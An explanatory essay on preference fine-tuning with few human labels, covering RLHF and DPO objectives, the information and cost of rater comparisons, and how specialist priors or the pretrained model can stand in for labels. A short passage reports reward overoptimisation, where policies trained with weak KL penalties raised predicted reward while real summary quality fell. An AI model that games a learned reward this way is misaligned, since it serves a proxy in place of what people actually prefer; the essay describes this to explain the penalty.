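# Preference fine-tuning with few human labels: how prior knowledge can replace data

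## What preference fine-tuning needs from people, and why it is scarce

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, in which developers adjust an already trained model to produce outputs people would choose. It relies on comparisons, also called preference labels, in which a person reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The method suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define, such as a good summary or a tactful answer to an awkward question. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), raters preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with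 175 billion.

Collecting comparisons takes money and attention, and in specialised subjects few people can make them well. Researchers are therefore interested in sample efficiency, which is how much a model improves per human label, and in priors. A prior is information about what people prefer that developers put into training before, or separately from, the available human labels. A specialist's formula or the pretrained model itself can serve as a prior. How much a prior saves depends on how informative the labels it replaces would have been.

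### One round of training

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another model's summary adds that this is his first ever date and that they will cycle there. If a rater reads the post and both summaries and picks the second, the record of that choice contains the post as the prompt $x$, the second summary as the chosen output $y_w$ and the first as the rejected output $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser").

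With thousands of such records in hand, the developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. They usually build it from the language model itself, with a new final layer that yields one number in place of word probabilities. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state in this form:

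$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. The function $r$ gives each output its reward, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, while a gap of 2 gives the better one an 88% chance. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it. Training the reward model $r_\phi$ means finding the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

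Next the developers hold the reward model fixed and let the policy produce answers to fresh prompts. (The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for producing outputs.) The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person judges anything at this stage, so whatever the human choices taught has to reach the policy through $r_\phi$. The objective is

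$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, and the first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is zero when they give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

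The penalty is needed because a reward model was trained on only a narrow range of outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and had people judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter road. The penalised problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this round to express the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can easily compute $Z(x)$, but Bradley-Terry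 needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone. Write $h_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the reward that the current policy implies, with the cancelled term left out. The loss over $N$ recorded comparisons is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - h_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

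The index $i$ numbers the comparisons. The loss is the same as the reward model's, with $h_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. Minimising it raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the reference model and lowers that of the rejected one. The corrections are largest where the policy ranks the pair incorrectly. DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop, but it still needs the same human choices.

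### What a single choice tells

For each comparison, the developer chooses what to show a human judge, pays for the judge's time and records one of two possible answers. The answer provides at most one bit of information, and it provides the full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the judge never errs.

Judges err, or at any rate they differ. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. For the Reddit summaries the researchers themselves agreed with each other 73% of the time. Suppose, as a simplification, that every pair has a better output, and that two raters find it independently and equally often, each with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is $a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and therefore

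$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}, \qquad I = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $I$ is the information in one label, in bits. An agreement rate of 73% gives $p \approx 0.84$ and $I \approx 0.36$. It takes nearly three such labels to carry as much as one faultless answer.

The number of bits per label falls quickly as agreement drops. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites 63% agreement for an early and widely used set of helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic, which by the same arithmetic comes to 0.20 bits per label. Two of its authors also judged 50 helpfulness pairs and 50 pairs of summaries. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs (about 0.49 bits per label) and 60% of the summary pairs (about 0.15 bits), though these numbers are rough because the samples are small.

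Raters presumably make most of their mistakes on pairs of answers that are close in quality, as Bradley-Terry implies, but they make some however wide the gap. For that reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes a constant 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Raters can also disagree without either being mistaken, because two careful people can want different things from an answer. Their disagreement is then information about people that a single reward score can't represent. Telling such disagreements from mistakes takes several labels per pair, but Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once, to save money.

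They also saved labeling effort by asking raters to rank four to nine outputs at a time. Nine ranked outputs yield 36 pairs. But nine outputs have only 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking holds at most about 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent choices could hold. Counting pairs can therefore overstate how much information a dataset contains. Because the pairs overlapped, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data when the team shuffled them all together as if they were separate examples.

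### How many comparisons, and at what price

Labels cost little in the first of the landmark studies, in which Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Raters compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with less consistent results. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing, and concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns.

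Collecting preferences takes more work for language, because reading two answers takes longer than watching two clips and the range of possible prompts is vastly wider. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons for one task, summarising Reddit posts, which took raters thousands of hours. InstructGPT, which had to handle whatever customers typed, used rankings from about 40 contractors on about 33,000 prompts. With four to nine outputs per prompt, those rankings yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

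*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes to label. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That is roughly 100,000 labels in total, so the paper's figure of "fewer than 500K pairs" with full human verification is a loose upper bound. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 per human comparison, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, compared with one or two cents for an AI-generated label.

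They also measured how many human comparisons it takes to improve a model, and the results are discouraging for small projects. Before preference training, the open model Qwen-2.5-7B beat the reference summaries in 41% of cases, according to an AI judge. After fine-tuning on 230 human-labelled examples, it won only 20%. It returned to its starting level at around 6,000 examples, or $7,800, and reached 53% at 12,000. The researchers suspect that a very small dataset damages a skill the model already has before it can add to it. Two other models, which could barely summarise before training, did not get worse, but they hardly improved until the budget reached $13,000.

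All these prices are for ordinary raters. For specialists, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting from October 2026, gives advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, advertises $60 to $150 an hour for lawyers and $110 to $250 for doctors, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. The same article gives an average of $31 for AI trainers. These rates cover many kinds of training work, including comparisons, so they allow only a rough estimate of the cost per label. At $250 an hour, a doctor who spends five minutes on each pair costs about $21 per label, or more than $200,000 for 10,000 labels. Even at these rates, there are not always enough people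 to do the work. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, but its chief executive still puts demand at three to four times what the company can supply, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

### Limits other than price

Labels also go out of date, because each one compares two particular outputs, and as training changes the policy, it stops producing outputs like those. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons for the game of Pong at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless repeating rallies. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, reports that reward models trained on the batches collected so far predicted only about 55 to 60% of the choices in later batches of static chat, and 50 to 55% in interactive chat. Guessing would get 50%.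 Adding a new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch and left accuracy on older ones stable or slightly better, so the old labels were still correct but seem to have covered different kinds of output.

Developers therefore buy comparisons in batches. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, describes a typical small contract as costing around $500,000 and delivering data weekly for six weeks. Much of the data in the early batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor settle what they want. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, buyers must book raters weeks ahead. If a team isn't ready to train when the data arrives, the data may be stale by the time the team can use it. Collecting labels continuously on the current model's outputs can greatly reduce the number needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues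 (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels collected this way to match the results from 200,000 labels on a fixed model's outputs, though the raters were simulated.

Personalizing a model to one user is limited by how many questions that user will answer, and nobody will answer 10,000 to set up an assistant. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tests personalization with fewer than ten answers per user and finds that a separate reward model for each user performs poorly with so little data. *PerSPL* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that a personal model has only its own user's judgments to learn from, whereas a model of the whole population can pool everyone's. Any solution has to draw on additional information, usually from other users.

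Some human preference data exists but is kept private. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and that vendors' standard contracts often forbid publication. The largest recent public datasets made for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data. Public datasets also vary in quality. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human dataset produced substantially worse models than another, and that cleaning it did not close the gap.

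### Is data the bottleneck?

The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) argues that models have improved mainly because developers bought more and better data, with at least hundreds of experts contributing to every skill. Its examples are worked solutions, rubrics and written reasoning, with little about comparisons, so it offers little evidence on whether more preference labels would improve models.

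*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which seems to conflict with the other evidence on comparisons, increased the number of prompts used to train the policy to more than 200,000. The reward model was already finished, and the extra data contained no new human judgments. The reward rose steadily, while scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly at first and then flattened out. Asghari and colleagues read the study loosely when they cite it as showing that current methods gain next to nothing from a large increase in preference data.

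When they enlarged the reward model's own training set instead, results kept improving, almost linearly with the number of distinct questions. That test used mathematics problems, where labels record whether a solution is correct rather than whether someone prefers it, so it isn't clean evidence about human comparisons either. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also concerns prompts, and reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts in training from 10% to 20% or 50% made the final model worse.

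Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model hold the policy back. Some of their other results are consistent with this. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. This would be expected if the stronger policy had less to learn from the same imperfect scores. On a test of general chat quality, the larger of two reward models did worse than the smaller. They suggest this may be because it fitted the noise in the human labels.

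If the reward model is the weak point, information about what people want is scarce, and more prompts or more computing will not replace it. It is less clear whether more ordinary labels would supply it. In an old study that gives the most direct measurement among those covered here, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, gaining five more points would take about 1.5 million comparisons for a single summarisation task. Noise in the labels also limits that accuracy. If each rater is right 84% of the time, even a perfect reward model would predict only 84% of their choices.

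## How much data a prior is worth

If more ordinary labels bring only slow gains, a specialist's guess may be a cheaper source of information. The natural unit for measuring that information is the label. Statisticians use the term "effective sample size" for the number of real observations that would carry as much information as a prior. For a single pair of outputs, we can calculate this number with a few lines of algebra.

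### One unknown gap

Suppose a hospital is training an assistant and asks doctors to compare a short and a thorough version of one answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of doctors who choose the thorough answer is $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the unknown reward gap between the two versions. Before any doctor votes, a specialist guesses the gap, and the developers write the guess as a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The mean is the prior's location, the value the specialist thinks most likely, and a smaller variance means the specialist is more confident. With a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25, the specialist is 95% sure that between 27% and 73% of doctors will choose the thorough answer.

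Now let $c$ be 1 if a doctor chooses the thorough answer and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of that choice, and its first two derivatives with respect to $\theta$, are

$$\ell = c\log p + (1-c)\log(1-p), \qquad \ell' = c - p, \qquad \ell'' = -p(1-p)$$

The second derivative measures how sharply the log-probability curves, and so how quickly a wrong value of $\theta$ becomes implausible. Its expected size, $p(1-p)$, is the Fisher information of one comparison. An estimate of $\theta$ from $n$ comparisons alone has a variance of about $1/(n\,p(1-p))$. The logarithm of the Gaussian prior has a curvature of $1/v$ everywhere. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, so the logarithms add, and their curvatures add too:

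$$\frac{1}{v_{\text{post}}} \approx \frac{1}{v} + n\,p(1-p), \qquad m = \frac{1/v}{p(1-p)}$$

Here $v_{\text{post}}$ is the variance that remains after the data, and $m$ is the prior's effective sample size. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, a prior with variance 0.25 is worth at least 16 comparisons. When 95% of doctors choose the same side, each comparison provides only 0.0475 units of information, and a prior with the same variance is worth about 84 comparisons.

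This is consistent with the earlier estimate that labels carry more bits when raters agree. Those bits concerned which output is better, whereas Fisher information concerns the size of the gap. If 95% of doctors favour the thorough answer, one doctor's choice nearly settles the ranking but gives little evidence of whether the true share is 95% or 98%. A developer who needs only the ranking would not buy those 84 labels, so the larger figure can overstate the saving.

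The same quantity appears in proofs about preference learning. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) gives a number of labels sufficient to learn a nearly optimal policy. That number grows with the square of $\kappa$, the largest value that $1/(p(1-p))$ can take. This worst-case guarantee treats every comparison as if it were the most lopsided one possible.

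Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, average the ratio of prior information to Fisher information over the prior. This raises the figure from 16 to about 17 for the hospital's prior, and from 84 to about 94 for a prior centred where 95% choose one side.

You can think of the prior as imaginary votes. Suppose a specialist expects a gap of 1, meaning that 73% of doctors would choose the thorough answer, again with variance 0.25. That prior is worth about 20 comparisons and has nearly the same effect as 20 imaginary doctors, 15 of whom chose the thorough answer. If 16 real doctors then split evenly, 23 of the 36 pooled votes are for the thorough answer, or 64%. Solving exactly for the most probable gap gives 62%.

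In training, a prior usually takes the form of a penalty. Adding $(\theta-\mu)^2/2v$ to the summed loss over the comparisons gives the same most-probable value as the Gaussian prior, so a developer who applies ordinary weight decay is already using a prior centred on zero. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, interpret a regularised loss this way and fit a Gaussian around the trained weights of a reward model. The Gaussian covers only the final layer, about 512 parameters, because the matrix of curvatures for a whole language model would be too large to store.

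How much data a prior is worth also depends on how noisy the labels are. In *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) studied samples that each come with a good-or-bad label. With noisy logistic labels, the estimation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. When the labels are always correct and the estimator treats each as a hard constraint, the error can shrink like $1/n$, so the same reduction takes only ten times as much data. A prior would then lose its value with much less data, but labels from human raters who agree 73% of the time are far from noise-free.

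### Borrowed patients

Medical researchers use the same accounting because patients are also expensive to recruit. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe a trial of the antibody secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease. The investigators gave the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to only 6, since eight earlier trials had shown how patients respond to a placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration announced draft guidance in the Federal Register (2026) on using priors in the pivotal trials that support a drug's approval.

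Each of the earlier patients counts as less than one new patient, because trials differ by an unknown amount. Comparisons from an older project with different raters should be discounted similarly, as should labels from an AI judge.

How much data a prior can replace depends partly on how that amount is defined. For Gaussian data with a Gaussian prior, the standard methods give the same answer. They disagree when the prior has heavy tails, which a careful specialist might choose to allow for surprises. In one of Neuenschwander and colleagues' examples, the same heavy-tailed prior is worth 33, 67 or 133 observations depending on the method. In another, the prior puts half its weight around −2 and half around 2. Either half alone would be worth 25 observations, but for the mixture the methods give 12.5, 13.7 and 0. The zero comes from a method that uses only the curvature at the prior's mean,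 where this mixture is flat.

They test whether each method is consistent, meaning that after $N$ further observations, the prior and the data together should be worth, on average, $N$ observations more than the prior alone. The averaged ratio passes, and the other methods they tried do not. That is a good reason to prefer it, though anyone who quotes an effective sample size for a non-Gaussian prior should still say how they calculated it.

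### When the prior helps and when it hurts

The calculation so far treats a more confident prior as worth more data, whether or not the specialist is right. Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, object that most measures of effective sample size also treat every prior as beneficial. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, distinguish how much information a prior contains from the effect it has. Arena, Waldorp and Marsman (2026), in *What is your Prior Worth?*, point out that people planning a study need a figure before there are any data. Measures that use the data are therefore too late for planning, but they can be negative when the prior and the data conflict.

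The effect is easy to work out if one pretends to know the truth. Let $e$ be the prior's error, the distance between its mean $\mu$ and the true gap. Let $I$ be the information per comparison, so that the estimate $\hat\theta$ from the data alone has variance $s^2 = 1/(nI)$. In the normal approximation, the posterior mean is a weighted average, and its expected squared error has one part from noise and one from the prior's mistake:

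$$\hat\theta_{\text{post}} = w\hat\theta + (1-w)\mu, \quad w = \frac{v}{v+s^2}, \qquad \text{error} = w^2 s^2 + (1-w)^2 e^2$$

The data alone have an expected squared error of $s^2$. Setting the combined error below $s^2$ and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

$$e^2 < 2v + \frac{1}{nI}$$

With $v = 0.25$ and $I = 1/4$, the right side is $0.5 + 4/n$. A prior that is wrong by 0.3 has a squared error of 0.09, so it helps at every $n$. A prior that is wrong by 1 helps with fewer than 8 comparisons and hurts with more.

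| Comparisons | Error, data alone | Error, prior wrong by 0.3 | Error, prior wrong by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.098 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.096 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.313 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| 128 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0039 | 0.0041 |

The bad prior adds the most error in absolute terms at 16 comparisons. In relative terms, the harm peaks at 32 comparisons, where the prior increases the error by a third, and falls to about 3% by 1,000.

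The same algebra gives a prior's real worth, meaning the number of extra comparisons that the data alone would need to match the combined estimate:

$$M(n) = \frac{(n+m)^2}{n + m\Delta^2} - n, \qquad \Delta^2 = \frac{e^2}{v}$$

$\Delta$ is the prior's error measured in its own standard deviations. If the prior is off by one standard deviation, $M$ equals $m$ at every $n$, so the nominal figure of 16 is correct. The prior that is wrong by 0.3 is worth 37 comparisons when there are 4 real ones, and about 26 when there are very many. The prior that is wrong by 1 is worth 2 comparisons at $n=4$ and −8 at $n=32$. As $n$ grows, $M$ approaches $m(2-\Delta^2)$, which is −32 for this prior. It can therefore waste at most 32 labels, which is a serious loss for someone who has 40 but trivial for someone who has 60,000.

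Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, found the same pattern in a simulation with Gaussian measurements. The true mean was 1, and every prior had the same variance and a nominal worth of 4 observations. With 20 real observations, a prior centred on the truth was worth about 6, one centred at 1.5 was worth 4, one at 2 was worth slightly less than nothing, and one at 3 was as harmful as losing about 9 observations. Their measure of error also includes the posterior's own variance, so these numbers differ somewhat from those the formula above would give. The prior centred on the truth was worth more than its nominal 4 because the nominal size describes a prior from a real earlier study, which would typically miss the truth by about one standard deviation, whereas a specialist may happen to be exactly right.

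### Location and confidence

The break-even condition is a special case of a result that Samaniego and Reneau published in 1994 and that Neath and Langenfeld (2012) review in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*. Neath and Langenfeld conclude that however far the prior estimate is from the truth, using it still beats ignoring it if it gets little enough weight. The prior hurts only when one is both "misguided" and "stubborn", meaning that the estimate is far from the truth and gets too much weight. For example, an estimate three standard errors from the truth helps as long as the data get more than 80% of the weight.

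Developers rarely know how wrong a specialist is, but they do choose how much weight to give the specialist's opinion. When the prior is wrong by 1, doubling its variance to 0.5 lowers its nominal worth from 16 comparisons to 8, but the prior then no longer hurts at any $n$. Its error at 4 comparisons falls from 0.68 to 0.56. The same change makes the estimate worse when the specialist is nearly right. For a prior wrong by 0.3, the error at 4 comparisons rises from 0.098 to 0.151.

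More generally, a prior can't hurt at any sample size if its squared error is at most twice its stated variance. Averaged over many gaps, specialists can understate their typical error by a factor of only about 1.4 before their priors do net harm.

In *AutoElicit* (2024), a language model plays the role of a domain expert and produces full prior distributions for ordinary prediction tasks. These priors often reduced error when few labelled examples were available. The improvement was large for predicting urinary tract infections from a private dataset. Human experts could refine the priors by describing what they knew in plain language.

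The normal approximation is least reliable with very few labels, where priors matter most, and it overstates how much information those labels provide. If two answers are equally good, four raters will still agree unanimously one time in eight. The best-fitting gap between the answers is then infinite, but even a weak prior keeps the estimate finite.

The harm from a wrong prior can also fade slowly. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), it may take significantly more observations for an estimate to stop depending on an incorrect prior. The result also assumes that the prior gives the truth some probability and plays no part in choosing the comparisons. A learner that uses a wrong prior to choose its questions can stay wrong for longer.

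### From one gap to thousands of features

A reward model doesn't hold a separate gap for every pair of answers. In the simplest version, a language model turns each answer into a list of $d$ numbers, its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the two feature lists in comparison $i$, and $V$ the covariance matrix of a Gaussian prior on the weights. The total information is then a matrix:

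$$V^{-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses the determinant of this kind of matrix to score possible comparisons. Comparisons are most informative when the answers differ a lot in their features and the raters are still divided. The number of labels a prior is worth varies by direction. It may be thousands for a feature that rarely differs between answers, and hardly any for one that differs very often. Arena and colleagues, who work on network models used in psychology, therefore calculate a figure for each parameter and an overall figure, the geometric mean of the others.

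Without a prior, every one of the $d$ weights needs data, and the best achievable squared error is of order $d/n$. A specialist may not be able to guess thousands of weights, but might reasonably believe that most of them are zero. Someone choosing a smartphone may care about price, camera and interface and hardly at all about where the factory is. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, worked out what that belief is worth. They assume that only $k$ of the $d$ weights differ from zero, without saying which, and they measure the average squared error of the predicted gaps over the pairs in the data. The best achievable error is then of order

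$$\frac{k \log(d/k)}{n}$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ features, of which $k = 20$ matter, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 106, so the labels needed for a given accuracy fall roughly 38-fold before constants. The logarithmic factor comes from having to find out which features matter. There are about $7 \times 10^{53}$ ways to pick 20 features out of 4,096, so identifying the right set takes about 179 bits. At the 0.36 bits per label estimated earlier for raters who agree 73% of the time, that is at least 500 comparisons. A specialist who could name the 20 features would make these comparisons unnecessary and leave only 20 weights to estimate instead of 4,096, a 205-fold reduction.

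The theorem's lower bound holds only if $k$ is at most an eighth of the number of dimensions that the compared pairs span, and if there are enough comparisons. Computing the estimator that reaches the bound means trying every possible set of $k$ features, which no computer can do for $7 \times 10^{53}$ sets. The practical substitute adds an $\ell_1$ penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. It achieves an error of $k\log d / n$, for a saving of about 25-fold in the example, if the relevant features don't overlap too much with one another or with the rest. Without that condition, the guaranteed error falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons.

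The constants are large. With gaps of at most 1 and the standard amount of Bradley-Terry noise, the upper bound for the ideal estimator is about 1,280 times $k\log(d/k)/n$. In the example, the bound drops below 1 only after about 136,000 comparisons, but a model that predicted no difference between any two answers would already have an error of at most 1. Such constants come from the proof technique and are probably a poor guide to real performance. The theorem therefore describes how the need for labels grows, but can't be used to decide how many to collect.

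Yao and colleagues also tested the $\ell_1$ penalty on artificial data with 100 features. It beat the ordinary estimate, most clearly when few features mattered and labels were scarce. They then trained reward models on two public preference datasets. When they froze the language model Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the 2,048 weights of a final layer, the penalty improved accuracy by at least 3%. When they fine-tuned whole models, the gains from the penalty were 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points across three models and both datasets. Each of those gains is for the best of 13 penalty strengths, so some of it may be luck.

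Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 points of accuracy each time they doubled their comparisons. By that rough measure, sparsity was worth about one doubling of the labels in full fine-tuning, while a 38-fold saving would be more than five doublings. The datasets and models differ, so this is only an indication, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that real preferences are less sparse than those in the example, at least in the features these models provide.

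### When the truth is not sparse

The number of features the penalty kept is consistent with this. On one dataset, it kept about 92 of the 2,048 features (4.5%) with 800 comparisons and 154 (7.5%) with 3,200. The other dataset gave nearly the same figures. If a fixed set of features accounted for people's choices, the count should eventually level off. Some of the growth may be an artefact, because the penalty weakens as data accumulate, but the pattern fits preferences that give a few features large weights and many others small ones.

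A model restricted to 20 features misses whatever the other features contribute. If the features are independent and equally variable, and 10% of the total squared weight lies outside the chosen 20, then 10% of the variation in rewards stays unexplained however many labels the developer collects. Using the single-gap figure of $4/n$ squared error per weight after $n$ comparisons, the full model's error is about $16{,}400/n$, and the sparse model's is about $430/n + 0.1$. The sparse model therefore has the lower error until roughly 160,000 comparisons, more than twice what Stiennon and colleagues collected for their summaries. If all 4,096 weights were the same size, the best 20 would explain only 0.5% of the variation, and the sparse model would be nearly useless.

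Unlike the harm from a misplaced Gaussian prior, this loss does not shrink with more labels, because a strict limit of 20 features assigns the truth zero probability. The $\ell_1$ penalty is less strict. It corresponds to a prior centred on zero for every weight, and developers can weaken it as labels accumulate, so that features with small effects enter the model once there is enough evidence for them.

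Sparsity also depends on how closely the features match the criteria people use. A doctor may judge answers by four or five criteria, such as accuracy and tone, but representing them may still take hundreds of a language model's internal features, because training doesn't require the model to have a separate feature for each criterion.

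## The pretrained model as a prior

Even a team that never consults a specialist has a prior, because the reference model has already learned from a large amount of text which answers tend to follow which questions. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to this model. If the reference model sometimes gives good answers, a modest number of human labels may be enough to make them common, but comparisons are a slow and expensive way to teach good answers to a model that almost never gives them.

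### Reweighting the reference model

The derivation of DPO relied on the exact solution of the penalised objective, which for a single prompt is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective shows why no other policy does better:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*]$$

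The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that this has the form of Bayes' rule. If we shift the rewards so that the best answer has a reward of 0 and the others are negative, which doesn't change $\pi^*$, we can treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is acceptable. The reference model is then a prior over answers, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the distribution of the reference model's answers given that they are acceptable. In principle, you could sample from $\pi^*$ without training by drawing answers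 from the reference model and keeping each one with probability $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose the reference model gives the best answer to a medical question with probability 0.001 and an ordinary one with probability 0.1, and the reward gap between them is 0.5. Under Bradley-Terry, 62% of doctors would choose the best answer over the ordinary one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the filter keeps every copy of the best answer and $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of the copies of the ordinary one. Out of 100,000 draws, 100 copies of the best answer and about 67 of the ordinary one remain, so the best answer becomes about 1.5 times as likely as the ordinary one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the filter keeps 37% of the ordinary copies, and the ordinary answer is still about 37 times as likely as the best one.

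The table adds the assumption that every other answer is exactly as good as the ordinary one.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Best answer against ordinary one | Probability of the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 to 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 37 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 to 1 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 220 to 1 | 96% |

The best answer becomes more likely than the ordinary one only when the reward gap exceeds $\beta \log(0.1/0.001)$, or about $4.6\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the gap must exceed 2.3, which means 91% of doctors would have to prefer the best answer. If the reference model gives an answer probability zero, no reward can raise it, because the product is still zero. A language model gives every possible text some probability, but for a long answer in an unfamiliar style, that probability can be so small that it is effectively zero.

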